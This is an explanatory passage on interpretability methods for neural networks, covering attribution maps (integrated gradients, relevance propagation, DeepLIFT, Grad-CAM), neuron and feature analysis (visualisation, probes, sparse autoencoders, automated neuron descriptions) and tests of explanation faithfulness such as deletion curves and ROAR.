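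However, this result doesn't rule out averaging over several paths. Averaging over all the paths that change one feature at a time gives Shapley values, which are also symmetric. The two methods agree on the small network but not in general. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x1 the full score of 1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley values give 0.5 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", so the axioms narrow the options but don't determine a single method.

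#### How the baseline changes the map

Suppose the baseline for the small network is (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 0). The ReLU is then on for only the first third of the line to (1, 1). The scores become 1/3 for x1 and 1/6 for x2, even though the two features have the same role and the same value in the input. The attributions from both baselines are complete, but they explain different changes in output.

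The usual baseline for images is all black. A black pixel is equal to its baseline, so the factor (xi - x'i) is zero and the pixel gets no score, however much the network relies on it. Goh and colleagues found that maps made with a black baseline mostly failed to highlight dark objects.

Goh and colleagues compared this black baseline with random noise on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. As in the RISE comparison, they removed the highest-scoring regions first and tracked the fall in the class score. On DenseNet121, the area under this curve was 23.63 with the black baseline and 21.51 with a single noise image (lower is better). The single noise image also increased the roughness of the maps from 1.52 to 1.62, but averaging over five noise images brought it back to 1.52. Goh and colleagues point out that a noise image is as unlike the training data as a black one, and they doubt that any fixed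 baseline suits every input.

Integrated gradients has nevertheless exposed faults in networks. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts molecular activity, several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

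### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus's "deconvnet" reverses the network's operations layer by layer, projecting one neuron's activation back onto the image to show the pattern that excites it. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same calculation as the gradient except at the ReLUs. A gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. The deconvnet passes a signal back only if that signal is itself positive, whatever the ReLU's input was.

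*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) combined the two conditions and called the result guided backpropagation. The table shows what passes through a ReLU under each rule.

| Forward input to the ReLU | Signal from the layer above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | -3 | -3 | 0 | 0 |
| -1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| -1 | -3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discarding negative signals gives cleaner pictures. *Striving for Simplicity* states that neither deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, so their values don't measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel or how much each pixel contributes to it. The values are better read as a rough picture of the image details that activate a neuron through positive signals alone.

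In the small network, this sketch is always blank. The hidden neuron lowers the output, so the signal that reaches its ReLU is -1, and both methods discard it. Both features therefore score 0 at every input, including (0.2, 0.3), where the true gradient is 1 for each. The features raise the output by switching off the neuron that lowers it, and a method that drops negative signals can't show this effect.

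The maps may also show little about which class the network chose. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both animals.

### Relevance propagation: dividing the score at each layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output score itself instead of computing a rate of change. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer:

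f(x) = sum of relevance in the last hidden layer = ... = sum of relevance over the pixels

Each neuron hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it. Let zij be neuron i's contribution to neuron j, which is i's activation multiplied by the weight between them. Let zj be the sum of all the contributions to j, plus its bias. Under the basic rule, i receives from j

Ri←j = (zij / zj) × Rj

and then adds up what it receives from all the neurons it feeds.

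For example, suppose that three neurons feed two neurons, A and B, which have no biases. A has a relevance of 8 and receives contributions of 3, 2 and -1, which sum to 4. It passes down 8 × 3/4 = 6, 8 × 2/4 = 4 and 8 × (-1/4) = -2. B has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 1, -1 and 2, which sum to 2, so it passes down 3, -3 and 6. The three lower neurons therefore have relevances of 9, 1 and 4, which sum to 14, the total relevance of A and B.

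The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. One remedy is to add a small constant ε to the size of the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance. Another is the alpha-beta rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Ri←j = (α × zij⁺ / zj⁺ + β × zij⁻ / zj⁻) × Rj, with α + β = 1

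Here zj⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions and zj⁻ the sum of the negative ones. With α = 2 and β = -1, inputs that contribute negatively get relevance of the opposite sign. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get none, which gives the positive-only rule.

| Rule | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = -1) | 13.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 14 |
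| Positive-only | 6.8 | 3.2 | 4 | 14 |

All three rules conserve total relevance, but neuron 3 ranks second under two of them and last under the other. Conservation is therefore a weak test of an explanation. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input a score with the same sign as the prediction, even inputs that count against it.

Biases can absorb relevance under the basic rule. In the small network at (1, 1), the hidden activation is 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the output neuron's bias. That bias takes all the relevance, and both features get 0. Gradient times input also gives both features 0, and Shrikumar and colleagues note that, without a stabiliser, the original rules are equivalent to it up to a scaling factor. The basic rule does not overcome saturation here, although Sundararajan and colleagues count relevance propagation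 among the methods that do.

Bach and colleagues also allow users to redistribute the relevance assigned to a bias among the neuron's inputs. If a user does this equally at both layers, the hidden neuron receives the whole relevance of 1. Its sum is -1, with -1 from each feature and 1 from the bias. The basic rule gives each feature (-1/-1) × 1 = 1 and the bias -1. Splitting the bias's -1 equally leaves each feature with 0.5, which changes the explanation from "neither feature" to "both equally".

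Researchers often use different rules in different layers. For tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule in the final layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers before it. A paper that reports only the use of relevance propagation therefore omits much of what determined its maps.

### DeepLIFT: propagating differences from a reference

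DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards in one pass, but it explains the difference from a reference input. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each neuron's activation differs. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the gradient with a ratio called a multiplier:

m = (change in the ReLU's output) / (change in its input)

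Multipliers combine across layers by the chain rule, as gradients do. A feature's score is its total multiplier times its change from the reference.

When the small network's input changes from the reference (0, 0) to (1, 1), the hidden neuron's sum falls from 1 to -1 and its activation falls from 1 to 0. The neuron's multiplier is therefore -1/-2 = 0.5, although the gradient at (1, 1) is 0. The weights before and after the ReLU are both -1, so each feature's total multiplier is (-1) × 0.5 × (-1) = 0.5. Each feature differs from its reference by 1, so its score is also 0.5, the same as under integrated gradients. The scores again add up to the change in output.

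The Rescale rule can hide an interaction between inputs. For example, a network can compute min(x1, x2) as x1 - ReLU(x1 - x2). At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), Rescale assigns 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. The RevealCancel rule computes the effects of positive and negative changes separately, each with and without the other, and averages the results, as in a two-player Shapley value. In this example, RevealCancel assigns 0.5 to each input.

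The better rule depends on the network. When Shrikumar and colleagues erased pixels to turn one handwritten digit into another, RevealCancel was the best method for identifying which pixels to erase. On simulated DNA, they got less noisy results with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. In the digit test, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was not common in that network.

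DeepLIFT does not satisfy implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) - 1 - ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 - 1) - ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), f and g both output 1. With a reference of (0, 0), Rescale gives scores of 1.5 and -0.5 for f but 2 and -1 for g, whereas integrated gradients gives 1.5 and -0.5 for both. They argue that this matters because training can arrive at different weights for the same function, and users would then see different explanations for networks that behave identically. The objection is weaker if the user wants to know how a particular network reaches its output, since f and g compute it differently.

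They say relevance propagation fails in the same way, but this depends on how it treats biases. If the biases absorb relevance, the basic rule gives 3 and -1 for both networks.

### The same network under each method

The table gives the scores for the small network at two inputs. At (0.2, 0.3) the ReLU is on and the function is locally linear, so all the methods that measure shares agree. They disagree only at (1, 1), where the output has saturated.

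| Method | What the score measures | At (0.2, 0.3) | At (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | Average sensitivity nearby | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive signals only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | Share, by linear estimate | 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | Share, after biases absorb theirs | 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0 |
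| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Share of the change from the baseline | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale, reference (0, 0) | Share of the change from the reference | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 |

### Grad-CAM: stopping at a late layer

Class activation methods trace a prediction only partway back to the pixels. They rely on the structure of convolutional networks, in which a layer slides small sets of weights across the image. Each set produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that records how strongly each location matches some pattern.

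The original method, class activation mapping (CAM), works only if the network averages each of its last feature maps Ak into a single number and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages, with weights wk. The map for the class is then the same weighted sum without the averaging:

CAM(i, j) = Σk wk × Ak(i, j)

Most networks aren't built this way, and converting one means retraining it. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a classification error of 33.4% for the converted VGG-16 network, up from 30.4% for the original.

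Their method, Grad-CAM, gets the weights from gradients instead. For class score y and a feature map with Z positions:

αk = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Ak(i, j), summed over all positions

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σk αk × Ak(i, j) )

The weight αk measures how sensitive the class score is to feature map k on average, and the activations show where that feature occurs. The final ReLU removes locations that count against the class. In a network that CAM can handle, Grad-CAM gives the same weighted sum as CAM, apart from a constant factor.

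Suppose the layer has two feature maps of four positions each, with activations (4, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0) and weights of 0.5 and -1. The weighted sum is (2, -1.5, -2, 0), and the ReLU leaves (2, 0, 0, 0). The resulting map highlights only the first position, although the first feature is also present at the second position.

Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer to make their maps because its neurons respond to meaningful parts of objects and are still tied to places in the image. The fully connected layers after it mix all locations together, leaving no grid to map. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their neurons respond to simpler patterns that many classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from these layers separated classes much less well.

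The drawback is low resolution. In VGG-16 the grid is 14 by 14, so a map of a 224-by-224 image has only 196 scores, one for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid by interpolation, which produces the familiar smooth blobs, so the outline of a blob is weak evidence of exactly which pixels the network used.

Guided Grad-CAM recovers detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", it highlighted the cat's stripes as well as its location. But the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, so that detail also misses negative signals.

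Grad-CAM's scores don't add up to the output. It also averages each feature's gradient across the image, so a feature's opposite effects in different places can cancel out. Bau (2024) says in *Salience Maps* that this averaging is justified by how well it works in practice, not by any simple theory. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps were very similar to occlusion maps and took a small fraction of the computation.

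### The choice of output score

Each of these methods also needs an output to explain. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores when they searched for images typical of a class, because a search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes.

Shrikumar and colleagues give a further reason to explain the raw score rather than the probability. Suppose the raw score is x1 + x2 and a sigmoid turns it into a probability, which is 0.5 at the reference (0, 0). At (50, 0) the probability is almost exactly 1, and DeepLIFT gives x1 a score of 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is again almost 1, but DeepLIFT gives x1 only 0.25, although x1's contribution to the raw score has doubled.

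Explaining the raw score avoids this, but it can highlight features that raise the scores of all classes without favouring any of them. For networks with many classes, Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract a feature's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to the class being explained.

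## How do we find out what a neuron or layer responds to?

A hidden neuron's activation is computed from the input, just like a class score, so attribution methods can explain it for any single image. But researchers usually want to know what activates the neuron in general. In a convolutional network, they usually treat each feature map as one neuron.

### Top-activating examples

The simplest approach is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate the neuron most. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) ranks images by the highest value in the neuron's feature map and crops out the patches that activate it. If all the crops show car wheels, the neuron appears to detect wheels.

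The top examples show only the neuron's strongest responses. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the behaviour being explained sometimes depended on weaker activations, which the top examples did not represent. The dataset also limits what a researcher can conclude. If every photograph of a wheel also shows a road, a researcher cannot tell from the examples which of the two the neuron responds to.

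### Activation maximisation: building an input

Activation maximisation constructs an input instead of choosing one from a dataset. With the weights fixed, it looks for

x* = argmax a(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for input x. The search usually starts from random noise and repeatedly moves the input a small step η in the direction of the gradient:

x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x

The resulting picture is called a feature visualisation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this procedure can find a local maximum but is generally not guaranteed to find the highest one.

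In the small network from the previous sections, whose output is x1 + x2 capped at 1, the search result depends on the starting point. With steps of 0.1, a search that starts at (0.2, 0.3) stops at (0.5, 0.6), where the output reaches 1 and the gradient vanishes. A search that starts at (0.8, 0.1) stops at (0.9, 0.2). Both are maxima, but someone who saw only the second would wrongly think that the network responds more strongly to x1 than to x2.

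For image networks, an unrestricted search tends to produce pictures that look nothing like photographs. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) explains that extreme pixel values and fine repetitive patterns can also cause high activations. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R, called a regulariser:

x* = argmax [ a(x) - λR(x) ]

A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. The constant λ sets its strength. Many researchers also shift and rotate the image slightly during the search, so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. Regularisers make the pictures easier to recognise by excluding inputs that would activate the neuron more strongly. Some of what a viewer sees therefore comes from the regulariser rather than the network.

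### Whether feature visualisations can be trusted

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations were unrelated to their behaviour on photographs. In one, they added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images. A neuron in the last layer passed on the signal for "feather" when the input was a photograph and the signal for "donut" when it was synthetic, so its visualisation showed a donut. When they did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use the same trick to mislead an outside auditor.

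This manipulation requires changing the network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified one, Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a class's visualisation with those produced by photographs. In the first two-thirds of the network, a visualisation of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as it resembled photographs of other classes, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat also differs in texture from a photograph. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because researchers had used visualisations to argue that those layers detect parts of objects.

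Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on the method. Suppose one neuron's activation is x and another's is x^10, where x is brightness between 0 and 1. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so their visualisations are identical, but at a brightness of 0.8 the first outputs 0.8 and the second about 0.11. More generally, if we know only where a neuron's minimum and maximum lie, and their values, no method is guaranteed to predict its other activations in an arbitrary neural network better than always guessing the midpoint between those two values. This is a worst-case result, so visualisations could still be useful for the networks that training produces.

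*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well example images help people predict what activates a neuron. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The experiment collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons in nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.

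When the reference images were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time. Synthetic visualisations helped less in every network where the researchers used them. Participants did no better with larger networks or larger training sets, and they did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. For most of the networks, a layer's position had little to do with how well people understood its neurons.

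Even the 80% figure depended on an easy test, in which the two new photographs were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with real reference images and came close to chance with synthetic ones, so people had learned to recognise the images that activate a neuron most strongly but had learned little about how it usually responds.

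Later methods have improved the visualisations. *VITAL* (2025) matches the internal activations of a visualisation to those of real images. In a study with 58 participants, it produced about ten times as many highly rated visualisations as earlier methods and did best in a multiple-choice test. This addresses the complaint that people cannot make sense of the visualisations, but the theoretical limit remains, because a better visualisation of a function's maximum still does not determine the rest of the function. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

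### Network dissection: comparing neurons with labelled concepts

Looking at pictures leaves the researcher to decide what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a dataset in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, they chose a threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of all image locations. They enlarged each feature map to the size of the image and marked the places above the threshold. The score for neuron k and concept c is the overlap between these marked regions, Mk, and the labelled regions, Lc:

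IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mk ∩ Lc| / Σ |Mk ∪ Lc|

The sums run over all images that have labels for that kind of concept. IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a neuron's marked regions cover 40 pixels, the labelled dogs cover 100, and 28 pixels belong to both, the score is 28 / (40 + 100 - 28) = 0.25.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues called a neuron a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since a neuron and a label that each cover 100 pixels need to overlap by only 8. A "dog detector" is therefore a neuron whose strongest activations overlap with dogs by more than a fixed minimum. It may not activate for most dogs, and it may activate for other things. The method also can't find a concept that nobody labelled.

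### Linear probes: what a layer's activations contain

A concept may be spread over many neurons, none of which matches it well. A linear probe looks for it in the whole layer. The researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records the layer's activation vector a for each, and trains a simple classifier on these vectors:

p(concept) = sigmoid(w·a + b)

The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the label accurately on new examples, the layer contains the information in a form that a linear formula can extract. This kind of research flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers used probes to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in the layers of language networks.

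A probe can detect a concept that the network does not use. Suppose a layer has two neurons and no later layer uses the second. If the second neuron is active exactly when a photograph was taken indoors, a probe will detect "indoors" perfectly, yet changing that neuron will never change the output. Such unused information is common because a layer can pass on properties of the input that are irrelevant to the task. A more flexible, nonlinear probe may also compute the concept itself from simpler information in the layer. One check is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success on the concept is little evidence about what the layer represents.

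To find out whether the network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) does this by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose a neuron seems to represent years, and the model correctly completes "The year after 2000 is". The researchers record the neuron's activation for that prompt and insert it while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the network may store the year in many neurons at once.

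### Concept activation vectors: does the output depend on the concept?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a probe with a gradient. To study the concept "striped", they trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for striped images from its activations for random images. The classifier's weights give a direction v in the layer, the concept activation vector. They then measured how quickly the class score h changes as the activations a(x) move in that direction:

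S(x) = lim (ε→0) [ h(a(x) + εv) - h(a(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

S(x) is the directional derivative of the class score along the concept vector. For a layer with two neurons, suppose the gradient of the "zebra" score is (2, -1) and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). The derivative is 2 × 0.6 - 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The overall result for a class is the fraction of its images for which S(x) is positive. Park and colleagues adapted this derivative to follow concepts during training.

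For the unused "indoors" neuron, v is (0, 1) and the gradient's second component is 0, so the derivative is correctly 0. But the method shares the weaknesses of the plain gradient. Where the output has saturated, the derivative can be 0 for a concept that the network relied on. The fraction also ignores the size of the derivative, so it can be 1 even if the class score barely responds to stripes in any image. And v depends on the example images, so if most of the striped examples show animals, it may point partly towards "animal". Kim and colleagues guard against chance results by repeating the procedure with vectors trained on random images, but this doesn't correct a biased set of examples.

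### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Many neurons activate for several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. For example, Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were also active on texts that had nothing to do with biblical concepts.

Part of the reason is that nothing in ordinary training requires a concept to have its own neuron, since the next layer can read any weighted combination of neurons. A network can also represent more features than it has neurons, provided that few features are present at once. This is called superposition. Suppose a layer has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and represents each feature by activating two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six features. If only one feature is present, the active pair identifies it. But each neuron belongs to three pairs and therefore responds to three unrelated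 features. When more than one feature is present, the active neurons may not identify them. For example, the features AB and CD together activate all four neurons, and so do AC and BD.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared networks of different sizes and found that larger networks did not have clearer neurons. They had considered that larger networks might, because under superposition features share neurons, and a larger network has more neurons to divide among them.

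### Sparse autoencoders: separating the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a first. It tries to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form. For an activation vector h,

z = σ(Wenc h + benc)

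ĥ = Wdec z + bdec

Here z lists how strongly each feature is active, σ is a nonlinear function that sets most of the entries to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of Wdec is the direction of one feature in the original layer. Training minimises

||h - ĥ||² + α × (penalty on z)

where α sets how strongly the penalty favours having few active features. A popular variant, TopK, needs no such penalty because it keeps only the k largest entries of z.

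In the four-neuron example, a good autoencoder would learn six features, one for each pair. When only A and B are active, it would represent them with the single feature AB instead of two ambiguous neurons. When all four neurons are active, three pairs of features fit equally well: AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. Each explanation uses two features, so we can't use sparsity to choose among them.

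### How stable and complete the features are

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn mostly different features when only their random starting weights change (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other training run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Only 30% of features were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% between autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Researchers initially hoped that sparse autoencoders would list all the features a network uses, but if such a list existed and the method could find it, both runs should have produced the same one.

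Some of the unshared features were interpretable, so a single run misses some interpretable features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automated test. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run still appeared in no other. Longer training made the runs more alike, while adding features to the list made them less alike. Autoencoders with an explicit sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders.

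Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group almost never recurred, and relatively few were in between. Having fewer features may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

The unstable features also mattered less to the model. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio chosen to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Unstable features more often responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

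Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space, even though their individual directions differed. The runs divided up the same information differently, much as AB with CD and AC with BD divide up the same activations. Researchers can therefore trust a feature that recurs across runs more than one that merely has a sensible description. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features across runs and built new autoencoders from the most stable ones. After brief further training, these reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders.

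Stability depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in autoencoders trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 64% of features were stable with k = 64, about 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. Its method also predicted fairly well from a single run which features would be stable, which would save researchers from training many copies.

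### Language models that describe neurons

A researcher can inspect a few hundred neurons by hand, but large language models have hundreds of thousands. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the feedforward layers of GPT-2 XL. The procedure has three steps:

1. Describe: GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
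2. Simulate: GPT-4 sees only the description and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of other excerpts.
3. Score: the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions are useless.

The Decoder reported that one of GPT-4's neuron descriptions read "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4's descriptions scored only about 0.15 on average. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, said that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Human descriptions scored better than GPT-4's, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) notes that they were also poor.

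Explanation scores fell in later layers of GPT-2 XL. They also fell steeply for larger models, according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). OpenAI suggested that larger models may do worse because later layers are harder to explain. Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to describe. In layer 10, the average neuron scored 0.147. Bills and colleagues searched for combinations of neurons that were easy to describe, and these averaged 0.718, but the comparison favours the combinations because the search optimised their scores.

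Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. Neurons activated on 64% of the texts that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the texts that activated a neuron fitted its description. A neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". In the activation-swapping test, Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons causally carried the concepts in their descriptions.

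A description can score well despite such errors because the scoring uses few texts. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description says "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if a scored text contains "2001". If 1% of texts do, five random texts will include one only about 5% of the time. EleutherAI, a research group, similarly notes that the overly broad description "the word stop" can get a high correlation even when the feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

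Choi and colleagues later described all 458,752 feedforward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about five cents each. They generated 25 candidate descriptions per neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert's. Because they had trained their simulator on similar automated descriptions, they repeated the comparison with an ordinary language model as the simulator. Both scores fell, but the automated descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34.

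Choi and colleagues found that the average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so the steady decline in GPT-2 XL is not a general rule. Their descriptions also scored much higher than those of Bills and colleagues, but the models, texts and simulators all differed, so the higher scores do not show that the descriptions were better.

These methods force each neuron into a single description, which *NeuronScope* (2026) argues gives vague results when a neuron has several meanings. The describing model also never tests its guess. MAIA, an automated agent for image networks, tests its description on images it creates or edits, then revises the description based on the neuron's activations. Atkinson and Feucht report that, for artificial neurons with known behaviour, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people.

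Cheaper scoring has made it practical to evaluate very large numbers of features. In detection scoring, a language model identifies which texts activate a feature, but not how strongly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that EleutherAI's version is about 150 times cheaper. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated scores to choices made in the scoring pipeline, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that structural shortcuts in public evaluation data can inflate the scores. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders were trained on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing, yet still yielded features with plausible automated descriptions.

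## How can an explanation be tested?

Nobody has a correct saliency map for a deep network to check new maps against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who already knew which input features mattered to the network's output would not need to estimate their importance. Judging by eye whether a map looks sensible measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness to the network.

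Knowing every weight isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, since the methods disagree even about the small network from the earlier sections. A test therefore has to start from what the scores are supposed to mean. The most common tests treat the scores as predictions of how removing part of the input changes the network's output.

### Deletion and insertion curves

In the deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues used to compare RISE with LIME, the investigator removes the most important pixels first, and a smaller area under the curve of class probabilities is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

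The two tests can disagree. Suppose the small network, which outputs x1 + x2 capped at 1, also has a third input, x3, that it ignores. The investigator starts from (1, 1, 1) and removes an input by setting it to zero.

| Ranking, most important first | Outputs during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
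| x1, x3, x2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

The ranking x1, x3, x2 wrongly puts the ignored input above x2. It ties for the worst score under deletion and for the best under insertion.

Real networks produce similar conflicts. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) report in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first often give contradictory rankings of the same methods. Removing the least relevant pixels first is the insertion test run backwards, provided the investigator fills in missing pixels the same way in both tests.

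### ROAR: retraining after removal

Deletion also produces images unlike any in the network's training data. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the original network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

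Their remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from random weights on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after removing random pixels. A good method should cause a larger drop.

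The procedure was first tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 useless features first. Removing features in that order quickly lowered accuracy when the model wasn't retrained, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 methods and variants on three image datasets, training five networks for each condition. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal at every level on every dataset. They also did no better than a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network. Averaging 15 noisy maps with SmoothGrad did not help. Squaring each noisy map before averaging did far better than random removal, as did taking the variance of the noisy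 maps instead of their mean (VarGrad).

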